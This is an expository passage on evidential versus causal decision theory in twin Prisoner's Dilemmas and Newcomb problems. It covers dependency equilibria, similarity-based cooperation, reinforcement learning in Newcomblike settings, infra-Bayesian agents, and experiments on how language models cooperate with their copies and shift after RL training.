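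Equal cooperation rates are easy to explain if the players match with some probability and otherwise act independently at their usual rate. Unequal rates that sum to one satisfy the algebra, but this kind of mechanism can't produce them. Suppose mirroring happens to both players or to neither, and neither player's act is evidence about whether it has happened. Then each player cooperates at their usual rate when mirrored. Mirrored players do the same thing, so their rates must be equal.

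Even with equal rates, EDT has a problem when α is above 1/2. If both players follow it, both are certain to cooperate, so the probabilities conditional on defecting, which they needed to reject defection, are undefined.

### Players who act as if mirrored

Daley and Sadowski avoid these constraints by not requiring the beliefs to be true. They want to describe how people play, and they treat the belief in mirroring as an error, "magical thinking". In their model each player has a personal α, but the players' actual choices are independent. Players correctly estimate how often an unmirrored opponent would defect, and their only error is thinking that their own choice makes a difference to the opponent's.

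They rescale each game so that mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1 and mutual defection a payoff of 0. The game is then described by two numbers, the gain a from defecting on a cooperator and the gain b from defecting on a defector. Players whose α is above some cutoff cooperate. When a and b are equal, the cutoff is a/(1 + a), which is 1/2 in the game above, where both gains are 1. When they differ, the cutoff depends on how many others cooperate. For example, if every α from 0 to 1 is equally common, the cutoff is about 0.71 when a is 1 and b is 3, and about 0.63 when a is 3 and b is 1.

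Daley and Sadowski also describe the behaviour without mentioning beliefs at all. They give five axioms about which games each player would cooperate in:

- Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes nobody's choice.
- A player's preference never jumps from strictly favouring one act to strictly favouring the other as a and b vary continuously.
- Someone willing to defect in one game strictly prefers to defect in a game with larger gains from defecting.
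- Someone who strictly prefers the same act in two games also prefers it in any game that lies between them.
- Of two players, the one who defects more readily is more sensitive to a, relative to b, when close to switching.

The last axiom is unusual because it compares different players. A player who defects readily is close to switching between cooperating and defecting only in games where defecting gains little. Most opponents cooperate in those games, so the gain from defecting against a cooperator matters more.

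Their theorem states that a group's choices satisfy the axioms exactly when the model can explain them with a distribution of α that gives each game a single equilibrium cutoff. One can also infer each player's α from the choices, but not whether the player is making a mistake, because, as Daley and Sadowski acknowledge, a follower of EDT who expects similar people to choose alike would behave the same way. To find out, one would have to check whether the players' choices are actually correlated.

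### Dependency equilibria

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, keep the requirement of a single joint distribution and ask which distributions are stable. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept in game theory, players choose independently and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A dependency equilibrium extends EDT from single choices to games. It is a joint distribution in which every act a player might perform has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it.

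In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, players' choices can also be correlated. A mediator draws a combination of acts and privately tells each player their part. A player who considers disobeying keeps the same beliefs about what the others will do, so the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. In a dependency equilibrium, a player who considers a different act also changes those beliefs.

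If both players in the dilemma sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, the two acts must have equal conditional value for each of them. That fixes both values of α at exactly 1/2, so the consistency test applies, and it yields the two families of equilibria that Spohn and colleagues describe. In the first, both players cooperate at the same rate x, with these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
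|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Defect | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Each player expects a payoff of x, which runs from 0 at mutual defection to 1 at mutual cooperation. In the other family, one player cooperates at a rate r between 1/3 and 2/3 and the other at 1 − r. Their expected payoffs are 2 − 3r and 3r − 1, so whoever cooperates less does better. At the extremes, the player who cooperates less expects 1, and the player who cooperates more expects 0, no more than they could guarantee by defecting.

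When both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, so conditioning on it is again undefined. Spohn and colleagues therefore define the equilibrium as a limit of distributions in which every act has positive probability. Suppose both players defect together with a small probability ε, and each defects alone with probability ε². A player who defects is then almost certain that the other has defected too, and expects a payoff near 0 instead of 1. In the limit as ε goes to zero, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) proves that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and that infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection.

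For players who are sure to cooperate, though, the case for cooperating depends entirely on the relative probabilities of defecting alone and defecting together as both go to zero. If the players defect alone with probability ε and together with probability ε², the distribution also converges to certain cooperation, but a defector now expects the other player to cooperate and expects a payoff near 2.

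Spohn and colleagues also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so individually rational players can always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. But they can also end up with a much worse one. Suppose two players receive 2 each if both say "high", 1 each if both say "low", and nothing if they differ. A distribution in which they always differ is a dependency equilibrium, because each act then has a conditional value of zero. The definition requires the players' beliefs to fit together but doesn't specify which beliefs they should have.

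Spohn and colleagues suggest that the players' choices are correlated because the players influenced each other beforehand. Two criminals with a long joint career may have come to think alike, and they need not stop believing this when the police put them in separate cells. This is a plausible common cause, but it is open to Eells's reply that a prisoner who fully knows his own frame of mind learns nothing more about his partner from his own act.

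*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibria to players who are unsure of each other's type, and so of what the other wants. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how to rewrite any dependency equilibrium of a one-shot game as an equilibrium between agents who each model their own behaviour and surroundings together.

### Measuring the similarity

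In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues instead let the players observe how similar they are. Two people each submit a program to play the dilemma for them. Before acting, each program receives a noisy number that measures how different the two programs are.

In their main example, each of two programs has a threshold chosen by its owner and cooperates if the number it receives is at most that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

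If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers hers by a small amount d. Her program now receives the value d plus noise and cooperates only if that is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d. The other program also receives d plus noise, but its threshold is still 1, so it cooperates with probability 1 − d. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by g. Then her expected payoff rises by 2d because her program cooperates less often, and falls by g × d because the other program does too. She breaks even if g is 2 and does worse if g is greater, so both owners choosing 1 is a Nash equilibrium when g is at least 2.

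This reasoning is causal throughout, because an owner who changes her threshold changes the number the other program receives and therefore what that program does. The programs resemble imitators more than twins, except that they respond to each other's design rather than acts. A follower of CDT can accept the result as advice about which program to submit, but would still defect when playing the game directly after seeing the number.

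The equilibria depend heavily on how difference is measured. With g equal to 2 and noise that has a single peak, the players reach equilibrium only at equal thresholds no higher than the peak. If the noise is normally distributed, half of it lies above the peak, so the programs cooperate at most half the time. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. They obtain a unique best equilibrium, with equal payoffs, only for certain symmetric games and restricted measures.

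### When players disagree about the correlation

Players without a reliable measurement of α have to estimate it themselves. Different estimates need not conflict, as Ann and Ben's distribution shows. But players can also disagree about the same quantity, and it is hard to see what would settle that disagreement.

Estimating α means comparing what the other player would probably do if I cooperated with what they would probably do if I defected, but I will do only one of these. Suppose I think α is 0.3, so I defect, and the other player defects too. Someone who put α at 0.9 would have expected the same result. Records of similar games help if people made both choices in them. But a player whose estimate always favours defection never collects the observations that might raise it. If the players are programs that have read each other's code, reasoning about the unchosen option also raises the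 problem of logical counterfactuals.

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that followers of EDT will often want to investigate the correlation before choosing. They will give up some utility for evidence that could change their decision, as long as they expect to gain more from it. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Without further evidence, cooperating and defecting have the same value. An agent who could learn α first would cooperate only when it was 0.8, gaining 0.6 half the time, so the information is worth up to 0.3. Finnveden thinks this works in a fairly commonsense way when the agents can gather evidence that makes their estimates converge. But if the evidence reveals what the other player will actually do, the agent has no correlation left to use and should defect.

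Correlations can also change when an agent changes. Finnveden considers an EDT agent that rewrites itself. He argues that the new version would try to benefit whoever was correlated with the original agent at the moment of rewriting, rather than cooperate based on its own correlations, and that it would look for evidence about who they were.

### Telling language models that they are similar

Language models are a natural test case because many share training data and two players may run the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models to maximise their own points in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and 1 added to each. They also told each model that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to the model's own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers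 at each step.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects almost always | Goes from no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, which it reaches between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects almost always | Peaks at 70% cooperation when similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |
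| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects almost always | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts | Cooperates slightly more |

Several models explicitly worked out the rule from the graded case. They read X as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, assumed that the other agent would otherwise choose independently, and derived a threshold of 50%. When Kundu and colleagues had Gemini reason at greater length, its switch from defecting to cooperating became sharp. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the rule predicts. Raising the gift from 2 to 5 lowers the predicted threshold to 20%, and with larger gifts Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once X reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. GPT 5.4 mini argued from dominance instead and defected even when X was 100%.

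Kundu and colleagues turn the rule into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. A player who considers switching strategy assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players must choose the strategy that is best when everyone plays it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b exceeds 1/2. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium.

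The experiments show how models respond to being told about similarity, not whether they can detect it. Wording mattered a good deal. Kundu and colleagues first told models "you are X% similar to your opponent", which some took to mean a general likeness, others correlated answers, and others answers drawn from the same distribution. The final prompt specified that the agents reason and reach conclusions alike. When the researchers gave the same information as a percentage difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude stopped cooperating. Cooperation also fell in a three-player game. Each setting had only ten answers, so small differences mean little. The researchers also mostly used inexpensive models at low reasoning effort, so stronger models may behave differently.

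They also computed real similarity scores for five of the models, based on how often pairs gave the same answers on existing tests, and had the models play using those scores. The payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. Average payoffs were about 1.7 with scores from tests of moral judgement and personality, but 1.02 with scores from a very hard knowledge test, on which the models often gave different answers. When the models instead rated their similarity after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high ratings even on the knowledge test, and the average payoff there rose to 1.62.

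But higher payoffs do not show that the scores were good evidence. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score carries no information about the other player, so a follower of EDT should ignore it. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

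## How learning agents acquire these correlations

In their experiments, Kundu and colleagues gave the language models similarity scores. An agent that isn't told about a correlation has to estimate it from experience, usually by recording what followed each of its acts in earlier rounds. Such a record may measure an act's effects or only what the act is evidence for, depending on what else differed between the rounds in which the agent acted differently.

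### Acts and plans as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter's *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* extends EDT and CDT to agents that act, observe and act again. In their model, a hidden state can influence both the agent's acts and its observations. The agent has a joint distribution over the state, acts and observations, which must give every act a positive probability. It plans backwards from the end of a fixed lifetime, so it never plans an act it will later prefer not to perform.

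The theories differ in the probability they use for the next observation e, after a history h, when the agent considers act a:

| Theory | Probability of the next observation | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h and a) | P(s given h and a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a and all later planned acts) | P(s given h, a and all later planned acts) |
| Causal | P(e given h and do(a)) | P(s given h) |

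An agent that follows sequential CDT still learns from its past acts, which are part of h, but does not treat the act it is considering as evidence. CDT has only one sequential version because intervening on later acts gives no evidence about an earlier observation.

The two versions of EDT give different results in an example about a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half of all agents are infected. Seeing a doctor lowers utility by 4 and cures the infection, which otherwise lowers utility by 10. An agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten with probability 1 if healthy and 0.2 if infected. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, so under both versions of EDT the agent should leave the kitten alone.

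An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten and 0.6 to meeting one. If it meets one and leaves it alone, its probability of infection falls to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent pays for the doctor. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan to leave any kitten alone, even though it may never meet one. This changes the two probabilities to 10/31 and 21/31 and the value to about −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor. A CDT agent sees the doctor, but would pet a kitten if it skipped the visit and met one.

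The −3.5 depends on how Everitt, Leike and Hutter model a plan, which they represent as the set of histories that fit it. They also give the agent a second, meaningless act if it falls ill without meeting a kitten. This act fits the plan half the time, so conditioning on the plan halves the weight of those histories. Without it, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1 and both versions would recommend the visit. If the agent instead conditions on being disposed to leave kittens alone, whether or not it meets one, its probability of infection is 0.2 and skipping is worth −2. What a policy is evidence for therefore depends on whether the policy is defined as a disposition or as a set of histories.

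Policy-evidential EDT also differs from updateless EDT because the agent recalculates after each observation. Suppose the agent can look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent values the plan of looking and then taking one box at $990,000. But it knows it would take both boxes after looking, so it chooses without looking.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

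Everitt, Leike and Hutter's agents start with an accurate distribution. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard theory of reinforcement learning uses Markov decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is its probabilities of choosing each act. For example, if drivers know that a type of self-driving car is timid, they may cut in front of it even when it happens to drive aggressively.

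In their version of Newcomb's problem, as in Aaronson's, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p with which the agent will take one box. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise. The average rewards are 10p and 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10.

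A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each act. After each round, it moves the chosen act's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. It usually chooses the act with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. The table shows what it would find if it began by mostly taking one box.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Average for the policy |
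|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing looks better by 5 in every row, so the learner does it more often and earns less and less.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that a learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, and in the long run it chooses only the acts it rates highest. Then any policy it converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if the learner keeps trying every act, adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and faces rewards and transitions that vary continuously with its policy. If the learner stops exploring, a weaker condition holds, which requires only that the acts it keeps taking have equal value. Such a learner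 could keep taking one box if it never found out what taking both would pay.

Every continuous problem of this kind has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach it. In a symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always picks its top-rated act, except for rare random trials, cannot settle there because it never mixes evenly. Learners whose probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates settled in simulations of an asymmetric version, provided they reduced their exploration slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which such learners almost surely never settle.

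The learner's agreement with CDT in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor knows. If the predictor knows only the policy, the act in any one round is independent of the prediction given that policy. If it instead foresees each individual act with an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, whatever the policy, and the same learner comes to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that this second version is an ordinary Markov decision process. In both versions the learner averages its rewards by act and has no concept of causation. Its averages agree with CDT in the first version and with EDT in the second.

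A learner that relies on its own history also avoids the usual mistake in the smoking lesion problem. Its genes are the same on days when it smokes and days when it doesn't, so its record contains no correlation between smoking and the lesion. If it learned from the records of a population, the correlation would appear.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set out in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of distributions without assigning a probability to each. It judges each policy by the lowest expected reward it could have under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

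After an observation, such an agent keeps track of what its policy would have earned in the possibilities that the observation rules out. Suppose a policy earns 10 if a coin lands heads and x if it lands tails, and the agent's set contains two distributions, with chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.2. After seeing tails, the agent values the policy at 5 + 0.5x under the first distribution and 2 + 0.8x under the second. These are the same totals it would have calculated before the toss, so the observation gives it no reason to abandon a plan, which resembles updateless reasoning. If the set contains only one distribution, the term for the ruled-out possibilities is the same whatever the agent does next, and the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

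In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. They first tested it on ordinary two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of paying out. With a single distribution, the new agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

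Aryal and colleagues then tested the agent on a Newcomb problem with prizes of 1 and 10. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy R forecasts "one box" with probability q = p(2R − 1) + 1 − R. The expected reward is 10q + 1 − p, which rises with p when R is above 0.55, the usual threshold for these prizes. The agent took one box above that accuracy and two below it. They say that it does so for the right reason, whereas a follower of EDT would get the causal structure wrong. But they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula for q, so the test shows that it can use a dependence between policy and prediction, but not that it can discover one. The agent also had no worst case to guard against, so any agent that maximised expected reward over policies would have chosen the same way.

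The worst case matters in Aryal and colleagues' other experiments. In one, an agent chooses between two levers whose chances of paying out can change every round. The first lever's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's stays between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does this even if the first lever keeps paying more, because an adversary might be arranging this. Some Bayesian agents did worse in their own worst cases, but they had been given priors concentrated on extreme possibilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever.

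In the last experiment, one lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents do, and some of their probabilities are badly wrong. Each Bayesian agent either chooses the act with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true ("Thompson sampling"). Regret is the expected shortfall in reward compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

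| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
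| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Planning for the worst case protects the infra-Bayesian agent against a badly wrong prior, but a greedy Bayesian with the right prior does just as well in the risky worlds. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The experiment involves no predictor or copy, so its scores don't help decide between EDT and CDT.

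### Agents that predict themselves

In the framework of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, whereas a standard Bayesian learner has hypotheses only about its surroundings. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the agent's own acts as well as its observations, so the agent can learn about its surroundings from what it does.

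To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies its credence in each universe by the act's probability in that universe, rescales the results to sum to one, and uses them to predict what it will observe. This is action-evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent would leave its credences in the universes unchanged while considering an act.

The researchers chose EDT because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. They set FDT aside as hard to formalise in this setting. They also argue that agents who take similarity into account make more accurate predictions on average. A causal decision theorist could accept those predictions and still deny that an agent should choose an act because of what it indicates about a twin.

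This approach produces cooperation between twins without logical counterfactuals. The agent only needs to give enough credence to universes where it and its twin act alike. There is no need to locate its copies or specify what would follow if its program had a different output. The framework obtains these credences from a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. Such a prior favours universes where the twins run the same program, because describing one program that runs twice takes less information than describing two different programs. The researchers prove that under this kind of prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, but the correlation may be too weak for EDT to recommend cooperating.

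The relevant credences can also be very small. After a long run of mutual cooperation, an agent's choice depends on whether it thinks it more likely that both players will defect than that it will defect alone, as in Spohn and colleagues' limit. Its experience doesn't help it judge which is more likely, because neither player has ever defected.

The agents' predictions become accurate if they give some credence to the true universe from the start. This is hard when agents model each other, because each one's hypotheses have to include the other's reasoning about it. The researchers prove that an idealised predictor exists that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Agents with accurate predictions come close to an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs. But their beliefs about what would follow from acts that nobody performs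 may still be wrong.

### Training a language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026) reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experiment used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. The stories involved subjects such as market stalls, fishing boats and racing drivers, and avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin". As in the previous section's game, a player who cooperated lost 1 and gave the other player 2, except that in some prompts a lone defector received 10 instead of 2.

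At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then strengthened answers that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training strengthens defection, even though every answer would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. Training continued for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour stopped changing.

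The researchers then asked Kimi about decision theory:

- Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct theory.
- On 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.
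- Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the original model never said yes in 20 attempts, and the trained model said yes 18 times.

Only three of the 24 changed answers concerned a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while seven involved a predictor. According to the researchers, training strengthens causal reasoning along with defection because answers that reason causally tend to defect and so score above average. They stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible. Most commercial training would not resemble a twin Prisoner's Dilemma so closely, and developers might easily reverse the effect with further training.

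Kimi may have learned general selfishness besides a decision theory. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and also became more selfish in other tasks, including one about dividing money. A similar change in Kimi could explain some of its answers about games with other players, but would less easily explain its answers about predictors or about which theory is correct. One could test this by training another copy of Kimi to defect against unrelated opponents and asking it the same questions.

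Defecting against a copy can also be consistent with EDT. Two instances of a model have the same probability of cooperating, but each samples its answer separately. If the model is uncertain what that probability is, its own answer is evidence about it. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the model's beliefs about that probability. The probability that the copy cooperates is then higher by v / [m(1 − m)] if the model cooperates than if it defects. With the payoffs above, EDT again recommends cooperating only if this difference exceeds one half.

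| What the model believes about its probability of cooperating | Increase | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | cooperating |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1/3 | defecting |
| It is exactly 0.5 | 0 | defecting |

So an EDT agent that had studied enough of its own past answers would also defect. This is a statistical version of the tickle defence.

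### Rewarding acts or policies

The change in Kimi's answers is poor evidence that CDT is right, because the scoring method already made a causal comparison. It compared answers from the same model, so it measured how much better one act did than another with the policy held fixed. A method that compared whole models would have favoured the one that always cooperates. Similarly, Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies instead of acts come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Greene's point about what an experimenter chooses to vary therefore applies to training as well.

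The person who sets the rewards can also affect which theory an agent appears to follow. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score that an overseer bases on the expected utility of their acts. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. In a perfect twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an overseer who follows EDT would give cooperating a score of 1 and defecting a score of 0. An agent that cares only about how its act affects its score would then cooperate, even if it follows CDT.

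Results like these can show which behaviour a training method encourages and what that behaviour earns, but deciding which theory is right takes a further argument about whether rationality concerns acts or policies. The learner's low earnings in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem just reopen the "Why ain'cha rich?" dispute.

The Kimi researchers also consider how developers might prevent the shift towards CDT. A model could choose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. With the original payoffs, that policy is always to cooperate, so training has no defection to strengthen. But if a lone defector receives 4 instead of 2, and every copy cooperates with probability p, each earns an average of p² − p(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) = 3p − 2p², which is highest at p = 0.75. The model should then defect in a quarter of its answers, and scoring each answer separately would teach it to defect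 more often than that.
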